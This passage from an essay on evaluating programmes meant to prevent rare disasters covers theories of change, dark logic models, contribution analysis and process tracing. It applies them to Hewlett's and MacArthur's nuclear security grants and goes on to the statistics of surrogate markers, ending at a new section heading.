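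The usual reply to the charge that diagrams must be shallow is to justify each arrow more fully. Taplin and colleagues recommend talking through every connection and treating any stumble as a sign of a missing step. Their example of a leap of faith is "Good teachers will lead to good grades." The World Bank asks evaluators to write down what else might have produced the result and to collect data on it. This seems a fair answer, but it does not help with the many diagrams that are shallow, and a group that drew a diagram to win a grant has little reason to look for its weakest arrow.

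Another complaint is that the models are linear, while real causes run in loops. For example, an accidental exposure frightens a laboratory's staff, who then work more carefully, so exposures affect practice as well as the reverse. Cartwright and colleagues reply that an effect can't come before its cause, so planners can write a loop out as a sequence of events over time. Careless work in March leads to an exposure in April, which leads to better practice in May. This sequence helps evaluators see that an improvement in May may have nothing to do with a course held in February, but it quickly gets long. BetterEvaluation's *Describe the theory of change*, a guide for managers, recommends simple linear chains only for fairly simple programmes, and suggests other layouts for those with several strands or with activities at many points along the way.

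### Negative theories of change

The standard diagram also has no place for harm, which programmes sometimes cause. In the English youth programme, girls who took part had nearly four times as many pregnancies as girls in the comparison group, even after the evaluators adjusted for other differences. The evaluators had not assigned teenagers at random and had lost touch with many of them, but they concluded that the programme was ineffective at best and probably harmful. Afterwards they suggested possible reasons, such as pupils feeling labelled as deviant because they missed lessons, but they had not thought of these beforehand and so had not collected the data to test them.

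A negative theory of change is a diagram of how the work could do harm. BetterEvaluation's *Negative programme theory* credits the technique to Weiss. Planners build the diagram from the same sources as an ordinary theory of change, including interviews, observation and earlier research, but put a bad outcome at the end. That outcome may be the opposite of the intended one, as with the pregnancies, or something different, as when a scheme to raise household incomes increases deforestation.

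In the biosafety programme, for example, training might make researchers more confident, which could lead to riskier experiments and more exposures. Strict rules might add paperwork, which could lead researchers to move their experiments to a laboratory with fewer checks. These chains suggest markers that a diagram of only the intended effects would miss, such as the number of high-risk experiments or the number of projects that move elsewhere.

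Public health researchers call these diagrams "dark logic models". *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* (2018) set out a table of possible harms before a trial of volunteers who advise their neighbours about alcohol. It then considered how people and institutions might interact badly, what similar schemes had done and what local people expected. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* (2025) used a dark logic model to find risks and unanswered questions in treating patients at home instead of on a ward.

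Many evaluators still skip this. Of 43 plans for evaluations that Britain's main funder of such work supported between 2010 and April 2014, 14 did not mention harm, and only one included a study of how harm might arise. A dark logic model will not catch every harm, but it takes only a few meetings, and in work on dangerous viruses an overlooked chain of harm could end in the outbreak that the programme was meant to prevent.

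### How evaluators use programme theory in practice

These benefits depend on evaluators using the theory once they have drawn it. Coryn et al. (2011) examined 45 theory-driven evaluations published over twenty years. In *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016) report that Coryn et al. concluded that evaluators had not meaningfully used the theory to form their questions, plan their work or interpret the results.

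Breuer and colleagues found much the same in 62 papers on public health programmes. Of the 44 that displayed or described a theory of change, 40 gave the long-term change it aimed at, but only seven gave assumptions and four gave indicators. Of all 62 papers, two described using the theory to choose indicators for monitoring a programme as it ran, four identified where the theory had broken down, and three reported unexpected consequences. Some teams may have done more than they published, but readers could rarely have learned from these papers which causal link had failed.

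Many of the theories also lack a clear basis in social science. Lemire reports that in a later review of 131 theory-based evaluations, 19 per cent did not specify where their theory came from and 60 per cent made no explicit use of social science. Another 17 per cent mentioned a social science theory without explaining how they had used it.

These reviews cannot show whether programme theory makes programmes better, because they examined how evaluators used theories and did not compare the results of programmes with and without one. Taplin and colleagues claim that a programme without a clearly developed model is almost guaranteed to fail, but offer no figures. In some encouraging cases, evaluators used a theory to identify unnecessary parts of a programme or to show how hard it would be to expand a successful pilot. Voss et al., in *Logic models for the evaluation of complex interventions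 in public health* (2025), still ask for more reports from practice to establish when and why each way of building a model is useful.

A better test would be to help a randomly chosen half of a group of similar programmes write and use a theory of change, then compare their results with those of the other half. Researchers could do this for job training or anti-smoking lessons in schools. For programmes to prevent rare disasters, they could compare only the markers, and a programme that had just listed its markers might improve them without making a disaster any less likely.

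## Judging a programme's contribution, with two nuclear grant programmes as cases

Evaluators can't use random assignment to test work on treaties, as they can with a programme in schools. If a foundation pays researchers to brief officials and the government later changes its policy, the evaluator has one government, one decision and no control group. Evaluators usually assess contribution instead, meaning the programme's part in a change that also had other causes. Two American foundations, Hewlett and MacArthur, funded work of this kind to help prevent nuclear disaster and hired the same consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate it. A few months after its evaluation, MacArthur announced that it was leaving the nuclear field.

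### Contribution analysis

John Mayne developed contribution analysis at the office of Canada's auditor general in the 1990s. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends the method where an experiment is not practical. The evaluator checks each link in the theory of change, looks for other influences on the result, and argues from the evidence that the programme did or did not contribute to it.

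ORS Impact's evaluation for MacArthur, by Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, describes a case that suits the method. In 2000 the United States agreed with Russia to dispose of 34 tons of surplus plutonium. It later began building a plant in South Carolina to turn half of it into reactor fuel. Critics, including groups that MacArthur funded, warned that this could help nuclear weapons to spread. The government closed the project in 2018. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the critics had helped to close it could follow the steps that Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, list in their review of the method:

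1. State the question of cause and effect. Did the groups' research and advocacy help persuade the government to close the plant?
2. Write the theory of change. The groups publish safer ways to dispose of plutonium, officials read about them and stop thinking the plant necessary, Congress permits closure, and the Department of Energy acts.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on each link, such as publications, records of meetings, and budgets.
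4. Assemble the case and look for its weak points. The obvious one here is money, because the estimated cost of finishing the plant had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014. Officials might have closed it for that reason alone.
5. Collect new evidence on the weak points, for instance by interviewing the officials who wrote the budget.
6. Revise the case, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

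The European Commission's guide *Theory-Based Evaluation* adds an initial check of whether the programme was large enough and close enough to the problem to have made a noticeable difference. If it wasn't, further analysis may not be worth the effort. The guide also advises evaluators to ask interviewees what evidence their opinions rest on, which matters when the interviewees received the grants.

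Mayne set five conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result: the theory is plausible, staff carried out the work as planned, evidence confirms the main steps, the evaluator has accounted for other influences, and the evidence rules out rival explanations. He later described a contributing cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that together are sufficient for the result, though another package might also have produced it. In South Carolina, the package may have been an enormous bill plus a credible alternative, since officials who wanted to stop paying still needed somewhere to put the plutonium and the groups had spent years explaining where it could go.

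This definition leaves out how much difference a programme made, which a funder needs to know. Perhaps the rising bill would have closed the plant a year later without any advocacy. Grants that brought the closure forward by a year and grants without which the plant would have opened both count as contributions, but they are worth very different amounts. Mayne argued that nobody can isolate a programme from its surroundings in complex settings, and that his method makes no counterfactual argument. According to Nielsen and Lemire, he also recognised that the people who pay for evaluations would keep asking "how much".

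The method also takes a lot of work. According to Nielsen and Lemire, two experienced users, Delahais and Toulemonde, said they could not promise to rigorously analyse more than a few causal questions at a time. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a brief by consultants who use the method to evaluate advocacy, says the consultants had not managed to carry out all the steps fully or in order. When they asked a conference audience whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand.

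### Process tracing

Contribution analysis involves seeking evidence but does not specify how much weight to give each piece. Process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events, helps evaluators weigh it. The evaluator works out in advance what evidence to expect if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* lists four kinds of test. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. Failing counts strongly against the claim, while passing supports it only a little. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, so passing strongly supports the claim and failing weakens it only a little. A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence whether the claim passes or fails. A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence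 either way, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

Bayes' rule quantifies these tests by multiplying the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a group's paper influenced a new government policy on plutonium. The hoop test is whether there is a record of the paper reaching officials before they finished drafting the policy. The chance of finding one is 98 per cent if the paper had influence, and still 60 per cent if it did not, because such groups send their papers out widely. The smoking gun is an unusual phrase from the paper that reappears in the policy. Given that the paper arrived in time, the chance of finding such a phrase is 30 per cent if the paper had influence and 2 per cent if it did not.

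| Test | Chance before | Chance after passing | Chance after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper arrived in time | 50% | 62% | 5% |
| Phrase reappears, after the first test is passed | 62% | 96% | 54% |

In the first row, passing multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, and failing multiplies them by 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. In the second row, passing multiplies the odds by 15 and failing multiplies them by about 0.7.

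The result is reliable only if the estimated percentages are. Gienapp and colleagues quote a grantee who knew he or she had been influential "when they lift my language and write it into law". Copied wording is good evidence of influence, and stronger than a matching recommendation, which two people can reach separately. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's 2018 policy on plutonium included some of a grantee's specific recommendations. If the chance of such a match without any influence was 15 per cent instead of 2, the second test in the example would raise the evaluator's confidence to 77 per cent, not 96.

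Befani and Stedman-Bryce, in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, call this combination "contribution tracing" and illustrate it with a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They say that explicit criteria for collecting and weighing evidence reduce confirmation bias. That seems right if evaluators write down the percentages before they see the evidence, since an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can justify almost any conclusion. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) describes a trial of a similar combination on a programme to improve girls' school performance and concludes that it was better than either method alone. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one trial by people proposing the method.

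Even a result of 96 per cent would concern only whether the paper influenced the policy. The evaluator would still have to ask what the government would have done without the paper and whether the policy made a nuclear disaster less likely.

### The Hewlett Foundation's grants

The Hewlett Foundation began its Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, when the chances of progress looked unusually good. Four senior American statesmen had just called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama, who had taken an interest in the subject as a senator, was about to become president. Over seven years the foundation made 128 grants totalling $24,740,736 to reduce the risk of a nuclear disaster. More than half the money went to five organisations.

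ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) drew mainly on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and programme officers. The evaluators asked where the grants had made a difference and where there had been meaningful progress, rather than whether the initiative had achieved its policy goals. They reasoned that policy can take decades to change and depends on events no grantee controls, such as the Fukushima reactor meltdown or Russia's aggression in Ukraine.

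They credited the grants with three main achievements. First, the grants helped turn a scattered group of researchers into a coordinated campaign, which contributed to the adoption in 2010 of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Second, the grants produced a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants. Third, they built expertise on nuclear policy in Turkey and Brazil, where there had been little or none.

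The claim about New START is the most important of these. ORS Impact thought it unlikely that Hewlett's efforts alone had secured the treaty, but reported that its passage had been far from assured and that the campaign was a key factor. The claim passes an obvious hoop test, since the grants began before the Senate voted. A smoking gun would be evidence that a senator changed sides because of the campaign, but the evaluation does not identify any such senator. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds, so the campaign was decisive only if it won over at least seven senators.

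The evaluation's evidence comes mostly from people who worked on the campaign or near it. Of the 35 interviewees, 15 were grantees and seven were advisers or foundation staff, who had reasons to think well of the work. However, many interviewees did not know that Hewlett's grants had allowed the Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker, to coordinate the campaign, so they were not praising the campaign to flatter the foundation.

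The initiative had set more than 100 policy targets, and programme officers found that over 80 per cent of grants had met their targets. But ORS Impact itself could not tell how candid the grantees' reports were, because grantees who admitted missing a target might have lost their funding.

The evaluators compared policy change to an iceberg, with treaties visible above the surface and better relationships and skills below it. Grantees at first described their work on relations between the United States and China as stalled or unsuccessful. When questioned further, interviewees said that the two countries had moved towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. ORS Impact concluded that the foundation should have set targets for such changes in advance. This is good advice, because without such targets the reported gains are weak evidence. Almost any seven years of meetings will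 improve some relationships, and repeated questions about progress will probably elicit some examples.

### The MacArthur Foundation's grants

MacArthur's programme, Nuclear Challenges, was four times as large and had a more definite goal. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. Its goal was for all countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stocks.

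The programme followed two pathways. One aimed to make the materials safer by improving how countries produce, store and dispose of them. The other aimed to protect the "nuclear regime", the treaties, national policies and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons. MacArthur put more money into the second pathway from 2017, because it feared what President Donald Trump would do to existing agreements. The main chain ran:

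research, unofficial talks and training → better-informed officials and open lines of communication → a stable regime by 2025 → a global agreement on materials by 2030 → no production and no stocks

Gienapp and colleagues found support for the first link. Besides the cases in South Carolina and Japan, grantees argued that American naval submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. Congress funded research on this at $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed that the grantees had influenced the legislation.

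Some of the evidence for this link is less convincing than it looks. MacArthur paid for fellows to work in congressional offices, and senators who had hosted one introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate at the time. But senators who care about nuclear weapons are more likely both to want a fellow and to introduce a bill. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not tell how much fellows had influenced such members or whether the members would have acted anyway.

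Evidence for the next link, from informed officials to a stable regime, was weaker. By mid-2020, two of the evaluation's four markers of stability had held. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons, and the number of weapons had changed little, although the evaluators could not connect either fact to the grants. The other two markers had worsened. The United States had withdrawn from a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and from a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and was leaving an agreement on observation flights. Leaders' statements also showed that they considered the regime unstable.

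Global stocks had barely changed either. The estimated stock of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, a change well within the 2019 estimate's margin of error of 130 tonnes. Plutonium rose from 505 tonnes to 520. The evaluators found no evidence that the grants had affected these totals.

The evaluators found no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030, meaning that progress so far had not made either clearly likely. Possible reasons were the hostile political climate and poor data. They also saw gaps in the theory of change. Grantees mostly briefed mid-level officials, while presidents and ministers made the big decisions. The grants covered so many subjects that it was sometimes hard to say how they would combine to produce the intended results. Several grantees had known little about the strategy when they received their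 money.

### Slowing a decline

Gienapp and colleagues used Liz Ruedy's scheme to sort gains into three kinds. Palliative gains slow a decline, stabilising gains keep things as they are, and transformative gains improve them. Most of the gains on the regime pathway were palliative. For example, when the United States turned against the Iran agreement (the JCPOA), MacArthur's grantees worked to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee said the foundation understood that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death".

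Whether that counts as success depends on the comparison. Progress from a baseline compares the present with the past. Progress against a counterfactual compares the present with what it would have been without the programme. Suppose the yearly risk of a nuclear disaster was 1.0 per cent in 2015 and 1.5 per cent in 2020, and would have been 1.6 per cent in 2020 without the grants. Then:

change from baseline = 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5 percentage points

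effect of the grants = 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 percentage points

The world became more dangerous even though the grants worked. Only the difference the grants made measures the foundation's contribution, so slowing a decline in safety can be a success.

MacArthur's grants, at about $17.5 million a year, might even have been a bargain. If a disaster would kill a million people and the grants cut its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would have prevented 1,000 deaths a year on average, at $17,500 each. If the true effect was a hundredth of that, each death prevented would have cost $1.75 million. If the grants did nothing, the money was wasted. What the evaluators observed is compatible with all three possibilities.

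The same distinction is a reason for caution about Hewlett's better record. Hewlett entered the field as a sympathetic president took office, whereas MacArthur spent much of its money under a hostile one. Equally useful grants would have looked transformative under the sympathetic president and palliative under the hostile one, and even useless grants would have looked better under the sympathetic president.

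Anyone running a failing programme can say that things would have been worse without it. The claim is credible only when its defenders can point to particular events that would have gone differently. As a starting point, Gienapp and colleagues report that grantees helped members of Congress stop Senate bills that would have led to sanctions on Iran. An evaluator could find out how close those bills came to passing and ask the undecided senators what persuaded them. Gienapp and colleagues also report that unofficial talks with foreign counterparts sometimes carried messages and questions from the American government. This is better evidence than an attendance list because it suggests that officials found the talks useful when official contact was difficult.

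Palliative work is worth more if it lasts until conditions improve. When MacArthur changed its strategy in 2017, it assumed that the main treaties could survive at least until the 2020 presidential election. That assumption gave the work an understandable purpose, but the evaluators said the theory of change did not explain how or when slowing the decline would lead to progress towards the goal.

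### What a stalled treaty shows

The longer-term goal depended on an international agreement, and the leading candidate was a treaty to ban further production of material for weapons. Grantees helped draft language for it and in 2018 advised a United Nations group preparing for negotiations, but formal negotiations never began.

The treaty's failure is poor evidence about whether the grants lowered nuclear risk, because the treaty would very probably have stalled either way. Countries hoped to negotiate it at the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and Pakistan had blocked talks there since 2009. Suppose the treaty had a 95 per cent chance of stalling if the grants lowered nuclear risk and a 98 per cent chance if they did not. Someone who first put the chance that the grants lowered risk at 50 per cent should then put it at just over 49 per cent.

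The stall is much stronger evidence about MacArthur's plan. A global agreement by 2030 requires several governments to change their minds, and the grantees had no clear way to persuade them. The evaluators were right that the agreement was not in sight. But grants could reduce risk somewhat without the agreement or the steps the plan listed as necessary, for instance if a country disposed of some plutonium or two governments avoided a misunderstanding in a crisis.

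### The decision to leave

The MacArthur Foundation announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work after a final round of grants. *Nuclear Challenges*, its public account of the programme, explains that the original strategy had a time limit and that the evaluation had found no foreseeable way to reach the programme's main goals. The last round was worth $30 million and supported new people and ideas in the field as well as some established organisations.

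In its account, the foundation also claims that the evaluation found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". The evaluators could not show that much. They found useful research, open lines of communication and some policy changes in individual countries, but had little evidence linking these to lower nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation was more careful in its summary of the findings, which called the evaluation one of several inputs to its review and said that using it to judge the wider field, or grantees' work in general, would be a misuse.

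People in the field could fairly reply that the foundation had done something close to that. A grantee objected publicly that MacArthur could have replaced its big bet with a more promising strategy, and that it instead gave up nuclear funding altogether without explaining why. MacArthur estimated that its grants made up about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for groups working on nuclear issues, so its departure would force some of them to cut staff or close. The grantee also noted that MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing its priorities, and that the officer who led its nuclear work had left. Those changes may explain more of the decision to leave than the evaluation does, although the foundation has not said so.

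The evaluation did not recommend that MacArthur leave. Gienapp and colleagues suggested changes such as closer coordination among grantees and more effort to involve the public, listed remaining opportunities, and described MacArthur as well placed to protect the regime.

On this evidence, the evaluation justified dropping the targets for 2025 and 2030, but not the conclusion that nuclear grants were a poor use of money. To reach that conclusion, MacArthur needed an estimate of what its next $10 million would achieve in nuclear work and elsewhere, which the evaluators were not asked to provide. The grantee's reply lacks this estimate too, because a shortage of money shows that a field is neglected, not that more money would make anyone safer. A foundation may reasonably prefer causes where it can see results, but it should recognise that this preference will tend to steer it away from preventing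 rare disasters.

### The markers since 2020

The evaluators were more worried about New START than about any other marker in 2020. The treaty was due to lapse in February 2021, and they thought its prospects for renewal were poor. Two days before the deadline, the United States and Russia extended it for five years. MacArthur's plan to hold on until after the election was sound in this case.

Joe Biden had promised during his campaign to seek an extension of the treaty, and Russia had already offered one without preconditions, so once Biden won, the treaty would probably have survived even without the work of the programme's grantees. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, and its terms did not allow a second extension.

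The other markers are mixed or worse, and there was no stable regime by 2025. No new country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons, but Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The number of warheads worldwide fell slightly by 2025 as Russia and the United States dismantled retired ones, while China's arsenal grew to about 600, roughly double the usual estimate for 2020. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests in 2023 and widened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons in 2024.

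MacArthur could say this confirms the forecast, since the goals it abandoned look out of reach. Its critics could answer that it left just as the work became more urgent. An evaluation of the final 52 grants, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that the programme ended "at a sensitive moment", when global nuclear risks were heightened. Both points are fair, but neither shows whether the grants had been reducing the risk.

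The departure removed a large share of the field's money within a few years, but it is a poor natural experiment because the war in Ukraine began during the same period. The war's effect on relations between Russia and the West would hide any effect of the missing grants on the main markers. Evaluators would do better to study smaller consequences, such as which unofficial talks ended for lack of money, whether officials found another way to communicate, and whether congressional offices that lost a fellow stopped writing nuclear bills. The answers would show what the grants had been adding at the first link of the chain, where the evidence for them was already strongest.

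## When a marker can stand in for the outcome

MacArthur's evaluators could show that grantees had influenced some laws and policies, but not that these made a nuclear disaster less likely. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug improves a blood test result years before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Statisticians have worked out what must be true for a marker to serve as a surrogate for the outcome, but checking their conditions usually takes data on the outcome itself, which the evaluators cannot observe.

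### Prentice's condition

The statistician Ross Prentice set the standard in 1989. He wanted a marker that would give the right answer about whether a treatment works, so that a treatment with no effect on the marker would have none on the outcome, and the reverse. His main condition was that once we know the marker, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If A is the treatment, S the marker and Y the outcome, this means

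P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

where the vertical bar stands for "given". Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, use a version that also allows for facts known before the treatment, such as a person's age.

If blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes in evaluating a certain pill, people with the same blood pressure will have the same rate of strokes whether or not they take the pill. If those who take it have more strokes, the pill may be doing harm that doesn't show up in blood pressure, or its users may have been less healthy to begin with. Either would disqualify the marker. Blood pressure could also pass this test for one pill and fail it for another, because the condition applies to a marker, a treatment and an outcome together.

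### The product formula

The condition leads to a simple formula when the marker is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the operator of a dangerous facility adopts a safeguard. Let p₁ be the chance of adoption with the programme and p₀ the chance without it. Let r₁ be the risk of disaster if the operator adopts the safeguard and r₀ the risk if it does not. Then:

risk with the programme = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀

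risk without the programme = p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀

effect on the risk = (p₁ − p₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

In words, the effect on the goal is the change in the marker's probability times the difference the marker makes to the goal. The last line follows from the other two only because r₁ and r₀ are the same in both, which Prentice's condition ensures.

Suppose that a programme raises the chance of adoption from 30 to 50 per cent, and that adoption cuts the risk of a disaster over the next century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the programme the risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 per cent. With it, the risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 per cent. The formula gives the same answer directly:

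(0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 2) = −0.2 percentage points

Evaluators can estimate the first factor by counting adoptions and comparing them with a control group. The second is much harder to estimate because the disasters are so rare that no record is long enough to count them. If several safeguards protect the facility, planners may try to estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each one fails. If adoption cut the risk from 2 per cent to only 1.9, the programme would be worth a tenth as much, but its adoption figures would be the same.

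The formula depends on three assumptions. The programme must affect the risk only through adoption. The gap between 2 per cent and 1 per cent must come from the safeguard, not from other differences between operators that adopt it and those that don't. The safeguard must also reduce the risk as much for operators the programme persuaded as for other adopters, which is doubtful if reluctant operators install it and leave it switched off.

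A programme can improve the marker and still raise the risk if it also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose that operators who feel protected start running more dangerous experiments, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk. The total risk with the programme is then 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent without it, even though adoption has risen by 20 points. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a marker associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. In this example, any side effect that adds more than 0.2 points to the risk would produce the paradox. Some AI safety work may have such side effects, for instance if it also makes AI systems more capable.

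### The heart-drug trial

Heart specialists encountered the paradox in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in the late 1980s. Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The theory of change was reasonable, and its marker was easy to read on a heart monitor.

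The researchers first gave patients the drugs and included in the main comparison only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned each of these patients to a drug that had suppressed their irregular beats or to a placebo. Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial.

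| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

At the placebo group's rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs probably killed more than 30 people in the trial. Most of the excess came from disturbed heart rhythms, which caused 43 deaths and cardiac arrests in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs seem to have provoked the fatal rhythms that doctors hoped to prevent, even while suppressing the milder ones on the monitor.

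The trial shows that a reduction in irregular beats was a poor guide to whether these drugs helped patients. The researchers had selected patients whose irregular beats decreased on the drugs, so the drugs would almost certainly have looked successful if judged by that marker alone. The trial doesn't show that irregular beats are harmless. They might be partly a sign of a damaged heart and partly a danger in themselves, in which case suppressing them by some safer means could still help.

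The researchers could detect the drugs' harm because deaths were common, with 89 among 1,498 patients in less than a year. If only one placebo patient in 10,000 had been expected to die in that time, and the drugs had still multiplied the risk by 2.4, there would have been about a 77 per cent chance of no deaths in either group. With no deaths to compare, the researchers would have had only the heart-monitor readings, which indicated that the drugs worked. Evaluators of programmes to prevent rare disasters usually have the same problem, because they can measure a marker but see too few disasters to check it against.

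### Hidden common causes

A marker can also mislead when the programme has no side route. Suppose that half of all laboratories are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, while the careless half have a 3 per cent chance. A new safeguard has no effect, but all the careful laboratories install it, because they install every safeguard, and none of the careless ones do. Accidents then occur in 1 per cent of laboratories with the safeguard and 3 per cent of those without it, which could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that it works.

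Suppose a programme persuades half of the careless laboratories to install the safeguard. Adoption rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the formula predicts that risk will fall by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 percentage points, but the actual risk stays at 2 per cent. Carefulness is a hidden cause of both the marker and the outcome, and the evaluators have mistaken its effect on risk for the safeguard's.

Prentice's condition fails here too. Among laboratories that have the safeguard, the accident rate is 1 per cent without the programme and about 1.7 per cent with it, because careless laboratories have joined the group. Knowing about the programme therefore helps predict accidents even when we already know about the safeguard. Assigning the programme at random would not solve this, because the laboratories would still decide whether to install the safeguard.

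*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes the problem as extremely common. Its example is a streaming service that wants to know whether a change to the product will keep subscribers longer. The service can measure viewing within days, but people with a lot of free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate how much an increase in viewing helps. The surrogate paradox can even appear if a change makes loyal customers watch much more but puts off customers who were already thinking of leaving, because average viewing and cancellations then both rise.

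### The surrogate index

A single marker rarely captures the whole effect of a programme. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining many early markers into one prediction of the later outcome, which they called a surrogate index. Their method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes who received the treatment and their early markers, but not the final outcome. The second consists of older records that include both the markers and the outcome, and it doesn't need to include who received any treatment.

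The analyst uses the older records to predict the outcome that usually follows each combination of markers, then applies those predictions to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for the treatment group minus the average for the control group.

As Hung and Chen set them out, the method needs three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison.** The treatment and control groups in the experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, which random assignment ensures on average.
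- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's condition, applied to all the markers together.
- **Comparability.** The markers must predict the outcome in the experiment in the same way as they do in the older records.

Adding markers makes surrogacy more plausible because each one may capture a route to the outcome that the others miss, but it does nothing to guarantee comparability. If employers valued a training certificate in 1990 and ignore it now, predictions from the old records will be wrong however many markers the analyst includes.

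Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California, where the long-term results were already known. Participants' employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate's standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, was 35 per cent smaller than when they used the nine-year results directly, because the actual outcomes include a lot of luck unrelated to the programme, which the index leaves out.

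A marketing study, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), made a similar check against customers' revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its index gave estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from the effect they eventually observed. Choosing which customers to target from raw short-term revenue brought no detectable improvement over existing practice. In both studies, though, the researchers could confirm the index only because they had waited for the real outcome.

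### Job Corps and other corrections

Later work has found cases where the surrogate index fails. Hung and Chen used data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American programme that trains disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the participants into two halves, hid the final outcome in one and hid who had been offered training in the other. This recreated the situation the index is meant for and kept the two halves comparable. The markers were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the outcomes were the same measures in the fourth.

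| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Effect on share of weeks in work |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | $15.30 | 2.87 points |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 0.80 points |
| Index corrected for hidden causes | $16.43 | 3.50 points |

The standard index showed less than half of the real gain in earnings. Hung and Chen attribute this to trainees earning little at first because they are in class instead of working. In the general records, people with low early earnings tend to earn little later too, often because they have fewer skills. The index therefore counted the trainees' low early earnings as a sign of low later earnings, although many trainees were giving up wages to earn more later.

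Because Hung and Chen also had the hidden data, they could test Prentice's condition directly. Among people with the same early earnings and employment, those offered training later earned about $8.60 a week more than those who were not, so the markers had not captured the offer's full effect.

Their correction relies on two extra facts that roughly indicate the hidden cause: whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The result came close to the randomised one, but the margin of error runs from about $1 to $32 a week, so part of the agreement could be luck. The correction still assumes that training affects later earnings only through the markers. Without data linking training to later earnings, no statistical method can detect an effect that bypasses the markers.

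Bibaut and colleagues, who work at Netflix, suggest using past experiments to check whether more viewing keeps subscribers. Each experiment changed viewing for a randomly chosen group of customers, so the customers' free time could not explain the change. If experiments that raised viewing by more also kept more subscribers, the link between viewing and retention is likely to be causal. The analyst can then use that link to predict the long-term result of a new experiment.

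Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, take a similar approach with 196 experiments at DoorDash, an American food-delivery company. They report that the data violated both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. To predict an experiment's effect on day 55, they use past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days. A company that runs hundreds of experiments a year can do this, but a foundation that makes one large grant to prevent a pandemic has no such collection of past experiments.

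An early marker also can't capture the later effects of a treatment that continues after the marker is measured. A new feature in an app, for example, may attract attention only while it is new, or may become useful only after people get used to it. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. They predicted the markers forward one period at a time, which reduced the bias by about 60 per cent compared with two simpler forecasts. Many safety programmes are also continuing treatments. Inspectors who keep visiting a laboratory may have a very different effect in their tenth year, when everyone knows what they look for.

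### Why an unprecedented outcome cannot supply the data

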